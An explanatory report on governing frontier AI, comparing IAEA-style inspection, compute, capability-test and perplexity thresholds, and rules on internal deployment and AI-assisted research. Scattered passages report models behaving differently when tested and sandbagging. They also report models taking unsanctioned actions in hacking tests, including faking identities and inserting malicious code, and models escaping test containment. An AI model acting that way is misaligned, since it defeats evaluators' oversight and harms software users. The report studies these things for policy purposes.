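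These powers help, but they don't quickly settle whether a country has undeclared material. At the end of 2024, 137 countries with comprehensive agreements also had the protocol in force. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. Lyman reports that the agency's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee finding every secret site. An AI inspectorate would need similar rights to look for undeclared data centres.

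The IAEA had existed for 40 years before it got the Additional Protocol. Developers who expect dangerous capabilities within a few years would need an AI agency to be set up much faster.

### Reporting a breach

The IAEA cannot use force to punish a country. Under its statute, the Director General reports a breach to the Board of Governors, a group of member countries. The Board calls on the country to remedy the breach and reports the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the country still refuses, the Board may suspend or end the agency's technical help, according to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna. By mid-2022 there had been six such cases, according to a VCDNP (2022) paper.

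Iran's case shows how long it can take to report a breach to the Security Council. The Board found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025 but needed a separate resolution to report it, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. The Board passed that resolution 15 months later, in September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Russia, China and Niger voted against. In the interim, Iran had been at war with the United States and Israel and said that attacks and threats had made normal inspections impossible. The IAEA (2026) had warned Iran in January 2026 that without declarations and access it could not rule out that material had gone missing.

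The inspectors could establish and publish that they had been shut out, which was useful, but the response depended on governments. An AI agency with the same procedure would have another problem, because the United States and China, the two countries it would most need to hold to the rules, can each veto a Security Council resolution.

### How chips resemble nuclear material

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) makes the fullest case for copying the nuclear system. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, wrote it in September 2024 and proposed an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor whether companies and countries followed them, and spread the benefits of AI. The agency would start by comparing published documents and test results, and might later inspect the largest data centres.

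Belfield answers the objection that AI is only software by pointing to the chips and electricity that training requires. He compares training to uranium enrichment, where the plant is also easier to find and monitor than the product. Fewer companies make the equipment needed for AI than for nuclear programmes. Each of the specialised goods on the nuclear export lists has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries.

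According to Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties if inspectors focus on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium powder because they are separate items, so inspectors can count them and expect the records to match exactly. But training doesn't use chips up, so the same chips can train a permitted model in March and a forbidden one in April. Inspectors would therefore also have to account for how companies used them, and those measurements, like measurements of plutonium powder, would have some error.

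Suppose a country declares a million chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 chip manages in training. If its records of their use are accurate to within 1%, about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year could go unaccounted for. Belfield described 10²⁶ operations as an emerging threshold for extra scrutiny and put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵. A 1% error could hide a training run six times the size of GPT-4's. Such a run would be modest today, but better software could still make the resulting model dangerous.

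Undeclared chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, including Belfield, acknowledged this in a 2024 paper.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A given bomb design needs the same amount of plutonium every year, but the computing power needed for a given AI ability shrinks as developers find better methods. If it halved every year, a model that takes 8 × 10²⁶ operations to train now would take 10²⁶ in three years. Belfield expects regulators to raise their computing threshold over time so that it covers only the few largest models. But an agency trying to control a particular danger, as the IAEA does, would have to lower the threshold and inspect more companies each year. Belfield accepts that large gains in software, or in training across scattered sites, would weaken his case.

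Material accounting also fails when model weights are copied. Stolen plutonium leaves a shortfall that inspectors can measure, but copying weights leaves the original file in place, so no later count will reveal the theft. An inspector would have to catch the copy on its way out. The thief also doesn't need to spend weeks converting the weights into a usable form, as with plutonium. Nothing in nuclear history corresponds to a company publishing its weights for anyone to download.

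The most serious difference, I would argue, concerns what inspectors are trying to measure.

Instruments can measure the mass and composition of plutonium, which determine how dangerous it is, but a model's danger depends on what it can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who built them, while judging an AI system's capabilities demands comparable skill. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem that inspectors don't face when weighing plutonium. An agency could therefore copy the IAEA's methods for chips and data centres, but it would need other methods to decide whether a model was safe.

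Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found further objections. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work. AI also changes faster than institutions usually respond, and governments have had no shared shock like the bombing of Hiroshima to convince them of the danger. Belfield replies that tests of new models can supply the missing evidence of danger. Tests might be enough for hacking, where a demonstration can be convincing, but they are less likely to settle arguments about models that nobody has built yet.

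Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it shows which policies are unlikely to work and makes ambitious ones easier to discuss. These are fair reasons to study the IAEA, but they give less support to copying it for AI.

### What countries would get in return

Countries accept nuclear inspection as part of a bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, the countries that had them promised to pursue disarmament and share civilian nuclear technology, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts. Access to that technology depends on accepting safeguards.

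Belfield's equivalent is access to chips. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Chips go out of date quickly, so a country could not stockpile them and then leave. The offer would probably appeal to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import advanced chips. Belfield admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries, and that countries might resent being divided into those allowed the technology and those denied it.

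China is the difficult case. American export controls already deny it the best chips, and Belfield says his agreement would at least offer a way to loosen those controls. But he thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely. Such an agency could keep standards consistent among its members, but it would leave out the main country American developers say they are racing.

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the later treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. A Chinese official could raise the same objection to an AI agency led by the United States.

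The treaty also places the lightest inspection requirements on the strongest countries. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States kept their weapons, and the IAEA inspects only sites it selects from lists those five governments offer. It does not claim that all their nuclear material is in peaceful use. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would inspect Brazil thoroughly but see only what the United States and China chose to show it, and those are the countries where it would most need strong powers to check frontier AI.

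### Chemical inspectors, aviation audits and CERN

The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to what AI would need in this respect, because it bans chemical weapons for every member, including the United States and China. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons also visit private chemical plants, so they have experience inspecting sites that hold commercial secrets. But Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, for fear of losing trade secrets. AI companies could object for the same reason, even if they support inspection in principle.

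*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) compares nuclear, chemical and biological agreements with export controls. It suggests that an AI agreement could include many countries while giving the leading AI nations permanent seats or extra votes. These privileges might persuade the United States and China to join, but they would also help both countries block findings against themselves.

International oversight of aviation is lighter than nuclear inspection. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise aviation, and the governments inspect the airlines. Trager and colleagues proposed a similar body for AI in 2023. As Belfield describes it, that body would certify countries, whereas the agency he proposes would monitor individual companies and data centres. Governments would find certification easier to accept, since foreign inspectors would not need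 to examine a company's models. It would work less well if a government wanted to help its own companies cheat.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a model for building AI together. Its member countries jointly fund and run shared facilities. Belfield explores a version in which the United States, its allies and their companies gradually combine their frontier training in one project. Its members would have fewer rival laboratories to inspect and less reason to race each other. They and China would still need some way to find out what the other side was building.

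## Deciding which developers, models and activities are covered

Legislators have to choose what AI inspections cover, whereas nuclear inspectors know what to look for because physics determines which materials can make a bomb. Anything outside the legal definition will not be inspected. According to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an American executive order (since revoked) called the most advanced systems "dual-use foundation models", while the EU's AI Act refers to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The definitions overlap but differ, and both describe models. A law could instead cover companies, or particular activities such as using AI to do AI research.

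### Companies or models

Laws that regulate AI models usually cover those trained with more than a set amount of computing power. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains that this threshold is appealing partly because it automatically exempts small developers, who can't afford such large training runs.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes covering companies instead of models. The law might apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies work at the frontier. They give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A law covering OpenAI as a company would have applied to o1-mini, but the model almost certainly used too little computing power in training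 to fall under SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed that year.

It can also be hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. Suppose a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a second model that stays below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the second model should inherit the duties of the first, and whether the answer changes if people did much of the work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also raises the possibility that future models will keep learning after release. Inspectors would then have no fixed version to test. Some risks concern the whole company rather than any one model, such as the risk that an employee sabotages safety systems or leaks training methods.

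Rules that cover companies based on their spending also have gaps. A newcomer that reached the frontier cheaply, perhaps through distillation, could stay under the spending threshold. An established developer could split its spending among subsidiaries unless the law counted them together. Legislators could close the first gap by also covering developers of any size whose models perform at frontier level. Regulators would then use spending to determine who has to register and admit inspectors, and each model's abilities to determine how much testing it needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the number of commercial users as another possible trigger, which could cover a widely used model even if others are more capable.

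### Use inside the company

A rule that takes effect only when a model is released does not address risks from its developer's internal use before then. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the safety laboratory Apollo Research, predicts that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first. This is already happening at Anthropic, which in August 2026 described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

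*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who said that in November Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult to control in internal tests. People inside the companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. The sources are unnamed, but an Anthropic spokesperson's response that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" supports the case for covering internal use.

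Internal use can be riskier than public use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often give researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read the company's code, change experimental software and start training runs, none of which a public chatbot can do. Accidents can also happen during testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in hacking tests. The models tried to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

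A strict rule about release could make the problem worse. If a government can block a model's release but not internal use, the company can keep the model and use it to build the next one. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation writes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Holding a model back protects the public from misuse, but staff can still use it inside the company, where outsiders have the least visibility.

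Internal use is difficult to cover because it often has no launch date. A model may move from an experiment to daily work over several weeks. Kwon and Casper found that the California and New York laws refer to models a developer uses "extensively" inside the company but do not define the word. They also imagine a model that a company assesses in January and modifies daily throughout February. By March its abilities may be very different, even though the company judged each change too small to report. Regulators also have to know that a model exists before they can ask for its records.

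Amodei's November proposal for risk assessments still needs a definition of when internal use starts. Anthropic says it trains many exploratory versions it never means to release, and a full assessment of each would be a lot of work for little benefit. The permissions that Kwon and Casper describe might make a better trigger. A developer would have to finish the assessment before it let a model change the company's code, start a training run or work for staff outside the team that built it. Inspectors could check the assessment's date against access records. Earlier tests would still need containment, since a model can break out of a test before it has these permissions.

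### AI that helps build AI

Using a model to build its successor should have its own rule because it affects how quickly every other risk grows. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei on the range of ways models can contribute to AI development. At one end, developers have for years used models to write code for filtering data or to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other, a model would build its successor without human help or understanding, and that model would build the next. To draw a line between these, Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly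 more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. He calls Anthropic's own 14-day wait an experiment.

A waiting period before a new model can be used for AI research gives staff and outside evaluators time to study it before it influences the next one. Research continues in the meantime with older models, so the effect depends on how often new ones arrive. If a developer finishes a model every 120 days, the newest model can work on its successor for 106 days after a 14-day wait, or for 30 days after a 90-day wait. If AI sped up the work so much that a new model arrived every 60 days, each model's successor would be finished before a 90-day wait ended, so the rule would slow the fastest developers most.

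Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from a very uncertain forecast. The figures for the longer wait also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption.

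Häggström calculated that waiting 14 days for each of six more generations of models would give humanity 84 extra days. He considers this hopelessly inadequate if the result may be extinction, and thinks Anthropic should stop. Lifland also favours a pause but sees some value in practising the technique. A developer could object that if it waits alone, its rivals gain an advantage. That helps explain why Anthropic chose 14 days while recommending at least 60 for everyone, though it also suggests that voluntary waits will stay short.

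Legislators would also have to define "use". Anthropic's promise covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so it depends on the purpose of the work. Amodei's proposed law would cover any use that enhances those capabilities, whatever the purpose. Some cases are harder than others:

- **Designing experiments or writing training code** would count under either wording.
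- **Generating training data or grading a new model's answers** should count as well, because the new model learns directly from the older one's output.
- **Safety research** falls outside Anthropic's promise. But a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably can also make them more capable, so the law might cover it.
- **General software work** is the most difficult. A model that fixes a bug in a shared tool may speed up research without anyone intending it.

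Inspectors would struggle to judge intentions from usage logs. A rule would be easier to check if it kept the new model away from training code, training data and the accounts of capability researchers until the wait ended, with listed exceptions for safety work. The law would also have to cover versions saved during training, since Anthropic's 14-day wait begins only after training ends. Without a definition of "significantly more capable", a developer could divide one large advance into several small ones.

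### Weights that anyone can download

These rules work only while the developer controls the model, so any test of an open model has to happen before it is published. Testers should remove the model's refusals and also train it further on dangerous material, because somebody else will do so after publication.

Publishing a model's weights lets researchers study it without the company's permission and lets startups build on it without depending on a rival. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that in July 2026 both companies were warning American policymakers about powerful open models, and noted that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. That commercial interest doesn't make the warning wrong, but it is a reason to judge open models by what a modified copy can do instead of restricting them as a category.

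National laws also have limited reach. Chinese open models trail closed ones by only a few months at hacking, so if an American law blocked an open model, users might soon be able to download a Chinese one of similar ability. Even a short delay could help cybersecurity by giving companies time to fix their software. It would help less with biological weapons, where Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage over defenders.

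### Small developers and fine-tuners

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it a little further for their own purposes. A legislator could regulate the original developer, the fine-tuner or both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyzes this choice using a game between the two companies. In the game, a weak safety standard that applies only to the fine-tuner can leave the product less safe than no standard at all, because a developer that expects its customers to do the safety work has less reason to do it itself. The result is theoretical, but it is a reason for caution about exempting the original developer.

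Most companies that fine-tune an existing model need no inspection. One that adapts a model to answer customers' emails, for example, adds nothing dangerous. Inspection matters when someone removes a model's safeguards, but this takes so little computing power that a rule based on the amount used for the modification would miss it. A law could instead forbid anyone to distribute a version stripped of its safeguards against, say, helping with biological weapons. Authorities could enforce this against companies and websites that host models, but probably not against an anonymous individual, so the original developer's testing before publication matters most.

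### Military and intelligence systems

Most proposals leave out military and intelligence systems. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers, including the heads of government of Canada, Germany and Australia, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. They asked for mandatory testing before deployment and work towards an international institution that could enable verification. They also said countries must use AI in line with international law, but did not mention armed forces.

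Amodei discussed military AI in June. He wanted democracies to produce AI-powered drones together and build up classified computing power. He also wanted courts and legislatures to oversee fully autonomous weapons, and he wanted their domestic use banned. These rules would restrict how governments use weapons but would not let inspectors examine the models inside them.

Governments have an understandable reason to exempt military models from inspection, since inspectors could expose secrets. But a military model may use the same weights as a public one, with fewer restrictions, and a model that escapes human control is dangerous whoever the customer is. A government could also avoid inspection by calling a training project military.

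A government that buys AI also has a conflict of interest when it inspects the seller. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over safety limits. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

A narrower exemption could keep military operations secret while still allowing inspection of how developers train and test the underlying models. Inspectors with security clearance could do this within one country. Inspection between rival countries would be much harder, but a treaty that excluded military AI would leave out the systems each side fears most.

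### Which harms count

The four tests in Amodei's June proposal do not cover economic harm, so a model that threatened millions of jobs could pass all of them. He listed serious economic disruption among AI's main risks in September, but the remedies he has proposed for job losses are separate measures, such as wage insurance and incentives for employers to keep workers.

Some critics think this focus leaves out the harm AI already does. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to the open letter that called for a six-month pause. They argued that regulators should deal with present problems, including the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Internal models can also cause social harm. Kwon and Casper describe a company that uses a powerful model to study its users' emotional responses and keep them engaged. None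 of Amodei's four tests would detect this use.

Defenders of a narrow law reply that other laws can deal with these harms. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, distinguishes domestic uses of AI, which governments already regulate, from frontier development, where enforcement is much harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are already illegal. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with a new safety law.

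This reply is convincing for fraud or abuse, where a court can identify who did wrong. It is weaker for job losses and concentrated power, which can happen without anyone breaking a law. But testing models before release wouldn't solve those problems either, because a tester who can find out whether a model helps someone make a pathogen still can't tell how many jobs will disappear after a thousand companies adopt it. A narrow list also guards against the political abuse that Amodei feared, since a government that could cite "social harm" might block a model because it disliked its answers.

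### One company under three rules

A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, spends $5 billion a year on AI. Its strongest model finished training on 1 March, and only staff use it, mostly to write training code. The public product uses an older model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and protected by a filter. Larkfield has also published the weights of a smaller model, trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. A twelve-person firm has removed that model's refusals and put the result online.

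Three possible laws would treat these models differently:

- **Release rule:** testers must approve any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations before the public can use it.
- **Company rule:** a developer that spends over $1 billion a year on AI must assess every model before internal use and before release, and must admit inspectors.
- **Waiting rule:** for 60 days after training a significantly more capable model, a developer may not use it to improve future models.

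| Model | Release rule | Company rule | Waiting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's unreleased model | No duty unless Larkfield releases it | Assessment before staff use it, then inspection | No work on future models until 30 April; other internal uses may continue |
| Larkfield's public model | Approval before release | Assessment and inspection | No effect now, because the wait is over |
| Larkfield's open model | No duty, because it is below the limit | Assessment before publication | No effect now, because the wait is over |
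| The small firm's modified copy | No duty, because it is below the limit | No duty, because the firm spends too little | No effect |

The release rule covers only the model that Larkfield already filters and monitors. The company rule covers everything Larkfield builds, but Larkfield could still use an unreleased model that passed its assessment on 1 March to start building its successor that afternoon, so the waiting rule is useful too. None of the three rules covers the small firm, so Larkfield's assessment of the open model would have to consider what such a firm could do with it. If Larkfield gave its strongest model to a defence ministry, a broad military exemption could remove that copy from all three rules, even though the weights were identical.

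## Deciding where a limit lies: computing power, capability tests and perplexity

Two of the rules in the Larkfield example depended on measuring the model. The release rule set its limit as a number of computing operations, while the waiting rule applied to any "significantly more capable" model but included no way to recognise one. The main possible measures are training compute, tests of dangerous abilities, and perplexity.

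A law can use a measure as a filter, to decide which developers must register and admit inspectors, or as a limit that no model may cross without permission. Mistakes matter less in a filter, because a harmless model that is wrongly included only has to go through some unnecessary tests.

### Counting operations

Engineers estimate the computing power for pre-training with a simple rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

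C is the number of operations. D is the number of tokens, the words or parts of words that the model reads during training. N is the number of active parameters, the weights that the model uses for each token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. When the model makes a prediction, each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations for each active weight.

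Suppose a model has 500 billion active parameters and reads 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

This is above both main legal thresholds, 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in the California and New York laws. If the developer stopped training at 30 trillion tokens, the total would be 9 × 10²⁵, which is below the American threshold, but the model would probably be only slightly weaker.

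Measuring training by the number of computing operations has several advantages. A developer has to reserve the chips in advance, so it knows roughly how many operations it will use before training starts and can notify a regulator. The unit is also the same at every company, and outsiders can compare the claimed total with a data centre's chips and electricity use.

### Why compute thresholds go out of date

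The number of operations used to train a model is a poor guide to what it can do, and is becoming a worse one. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), also reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without a training run above 10²⁶. If so, a law that relied on that number alone would miss the models that legislators most wanted to cover.

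Kaplan gives better training methods as the main reason, but there are others. The formula above covers only the text that a model is trained on in pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates many attempts at each problem, which takes about two operations per active weight for every token, and is then trained on them, which takes about six. If the model in the example generated and was trained on 10 trillion tokens in this way, this would add 4 × 10²⁵ operations. A law can include these in the total, but an operation used for reinforcement learning may improve a model more than one used for pre-training, so two models with equal totals can differ a lot in capability.

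The total doesn't include the computing power used to run the model. The example model needs about 10¹⁵ operations to write a 1,000-token answer and 10¹⁸ to reason for a million tokens first. The longer attempt may solve problems that the shorter one can't, even though the weights are the same. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws around the world assumed larger pre-training runs were the path to more advanced AI just as companies were turning to this kind of reasoning. He also thought that pre-training might be reaching its limits. OpenAI's later results contradict that, but his point about the laws still holds.

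Distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's answers, creates another gap. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens of those answers takes only 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both legal thresholds, yet the small model may inherit much of the stronger model's ability.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score had been falling about 13-fold a year. That figure is for using models, so it can't be applied directly to training. But even a yearly halving of the computing power needed for training, the rate assumed in the comparison with plutonium, would soon undermine a fixed threshold. If the requirement fell fivefold a year, training the model in the example would take only 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations after one year.

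Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a compute threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, according to 机器之心. That threshold would cover more of today's frontier models, and because it applies only to large developers, legislators could keep lowering it without bringing in small companies. Compute remains useful as a filter because it gives regulators early notice of large projects, but it isn't a good way to decide which models are dangerous.

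### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability threshold describes something a model must not be able to do, or must not do without strong safeguards. This is closer to what legislators care about, but much harder to measure.

To enforce a rule against models that help novices make biological weapons, a regulator could have testers give novices a harmless practice task, some with the model and some without. The regulator would then have to decide how large a difference in success rates is dangerous. If 10% of novices succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it, testers with 40 people in each group would expect about four successes against eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need about 200 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the doubling.

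A developer that finishes a new model every few months is unlikely to run a trial of that size for each one. Question sets and automated tasks are much cheaper, but a high score on them is weaker evidence that a real person could build a weapon.

These cheaper tests also saturate. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, the scores can't distinguish a slightly better model from a far better one, so a threshold based on them is of little use. Software tasks show how fast this can happen. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

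Someone has to write the harder tasks and time people attempting them. Three people each attempting 50 tasks of 27 hours would need 4,050 hours in total, about two working years. At the current rate, models would have a time horizon of 54 hours within four months.

A low score can also mislead. If testers ask a model to carry out an attack 100 times and it fails every time, they can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3%. An attacker who tried 1,000 times might still succeed up to about 30 times.

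Even that calculation assumes that the attacker is no better than the testers at using the model. An attacker may give it better tools, let it reason for longer or train it further. The model may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. A regulator can allow for this by setting the threshold well below the dangerous level, requiring extra safeguards once a model can do some of the steps towards a weapon rather than all of them. Testers should also report how hard they tried, because a month of testing may reveal abilities that an afternoon would miss.

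Some researchers combine many tests into a single index. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best known, and Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI. An index can stay useful longer than any one test because researchers can add harder tests as models do well on the old ones. But a general score doesn't show which dangers a model poses. The score also depends on how testers run the models. Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with public settings, so its comparison between the companies is not quite fair.

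### How perplexity works

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so testing it requires no exam questions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) argues that AI developers' many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, learning to predict a very large body of data. The better a model predicts new text, the more it has learned.

To calculate it, testers take text that the model has not seen and look up the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. They then average the logarithms:

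log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gave the first token, and n is the number of tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss" or "cross-entropy loss". A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a log-perplexity of zero and a perplexity of 1.

For example, a model might predict a short line of computer code, "return total / count", as follows.

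| Token | Probability the model gave it | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| return | 50% | 0.693 |
| total | 20% | 1.609 |
| / | 50% | 0.693 |
| count | 80% | 0.223 |
| **Average** | | **0.805** |

The perplexity is e^0.805, or about 2.2, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens each time. If a better model gave "total" a probability of 40%, the log-perplexity would fall to 0.631.

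OpenAI published log-perplexities, although people usually call them perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains OpenAI's chart using natural logarithms, as in the example. With logarithms to base 2, the same scores would correspond to lower perplexities, so a legal limit would have to specify the base.

It would also have to specify the unit of text over which the score is averaged. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and a model that split the line of code into five tokens would score 0.644 instead of 0.805, even if it assigned the whole line the same probability. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this. The score also depends on the text, so developers would have to run their models on the same text and keep it out of the training data.

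### OpenAI's scores and what they predict

OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. The scores fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model. An unreleased model from November scored 0.732. Small differences in score accumulate over a long text. On a file of 1,000 tokens, a model that scores 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about 10⁶⁵ times as high as one that scores 0.91.

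Pachocki matched perplexity scores to abilities. As the scores fell, fluent conversation appeared first, then expert hacking, and results in research mathematics appeared near 0.76. He expects further large changes between 0.68 and 0.70. Perplexity appeals to people who want an early warning because the score can keep falling steadily while new abilities appear that no one has thought to test.

However, the abilities were matched to scores only afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of frontier AI development, responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A regulator who saw that a model had reached 0.70 would not know from this what the model could do. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI also admits its sample of text was small. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements",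 so he did not intend perplexity to be the only measure.

METR's analysis of the same data suggests that models would soon reach any limit in this range. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores of the released models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If progress continued at the faster rate, the November model's successors would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four, compared with about 17 and 28 months at the old rate.

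Several people doubt that the faster rate reflects a lasting change. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it, partly because recent models train on more code. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, offers a simpler explanation, that OpenAI struggled to scale up pre-training for two years and then benefited from two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

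Anthropic's figures give this second explanation some support. Its models' log-perplexity fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and then to 0.225 for an internal model in November. The rate of decline rose from about 0.025 a year to 0.043, which is less than a doubling. These rates are rough because they come from only three models, but an industry-wide breakthrough in pre-training should have produced a larger change at Anthropic too.

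General capability indices have not accelerated as sharply as OpenAI's perplexity. On 5 December METR researchers hypothesised that the gap may arise because models differ in how much they gain from extra output tokens, as Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Whatever the explanation, a given fall in perplexity doesn't reliably produce a given gain in ability, which matters a great deal for a treaty that relies on perplexity to set a limit.

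### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic published its own scores on 4 December and argued against using them as a limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls perplexity an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The first is that perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses everything the model learns afterwards. The figures reported by 机器之心 show how much this can be. (A lower log-perplexity is better, and a higher AECI is better.)

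| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, on its own code** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic, on its own measure** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
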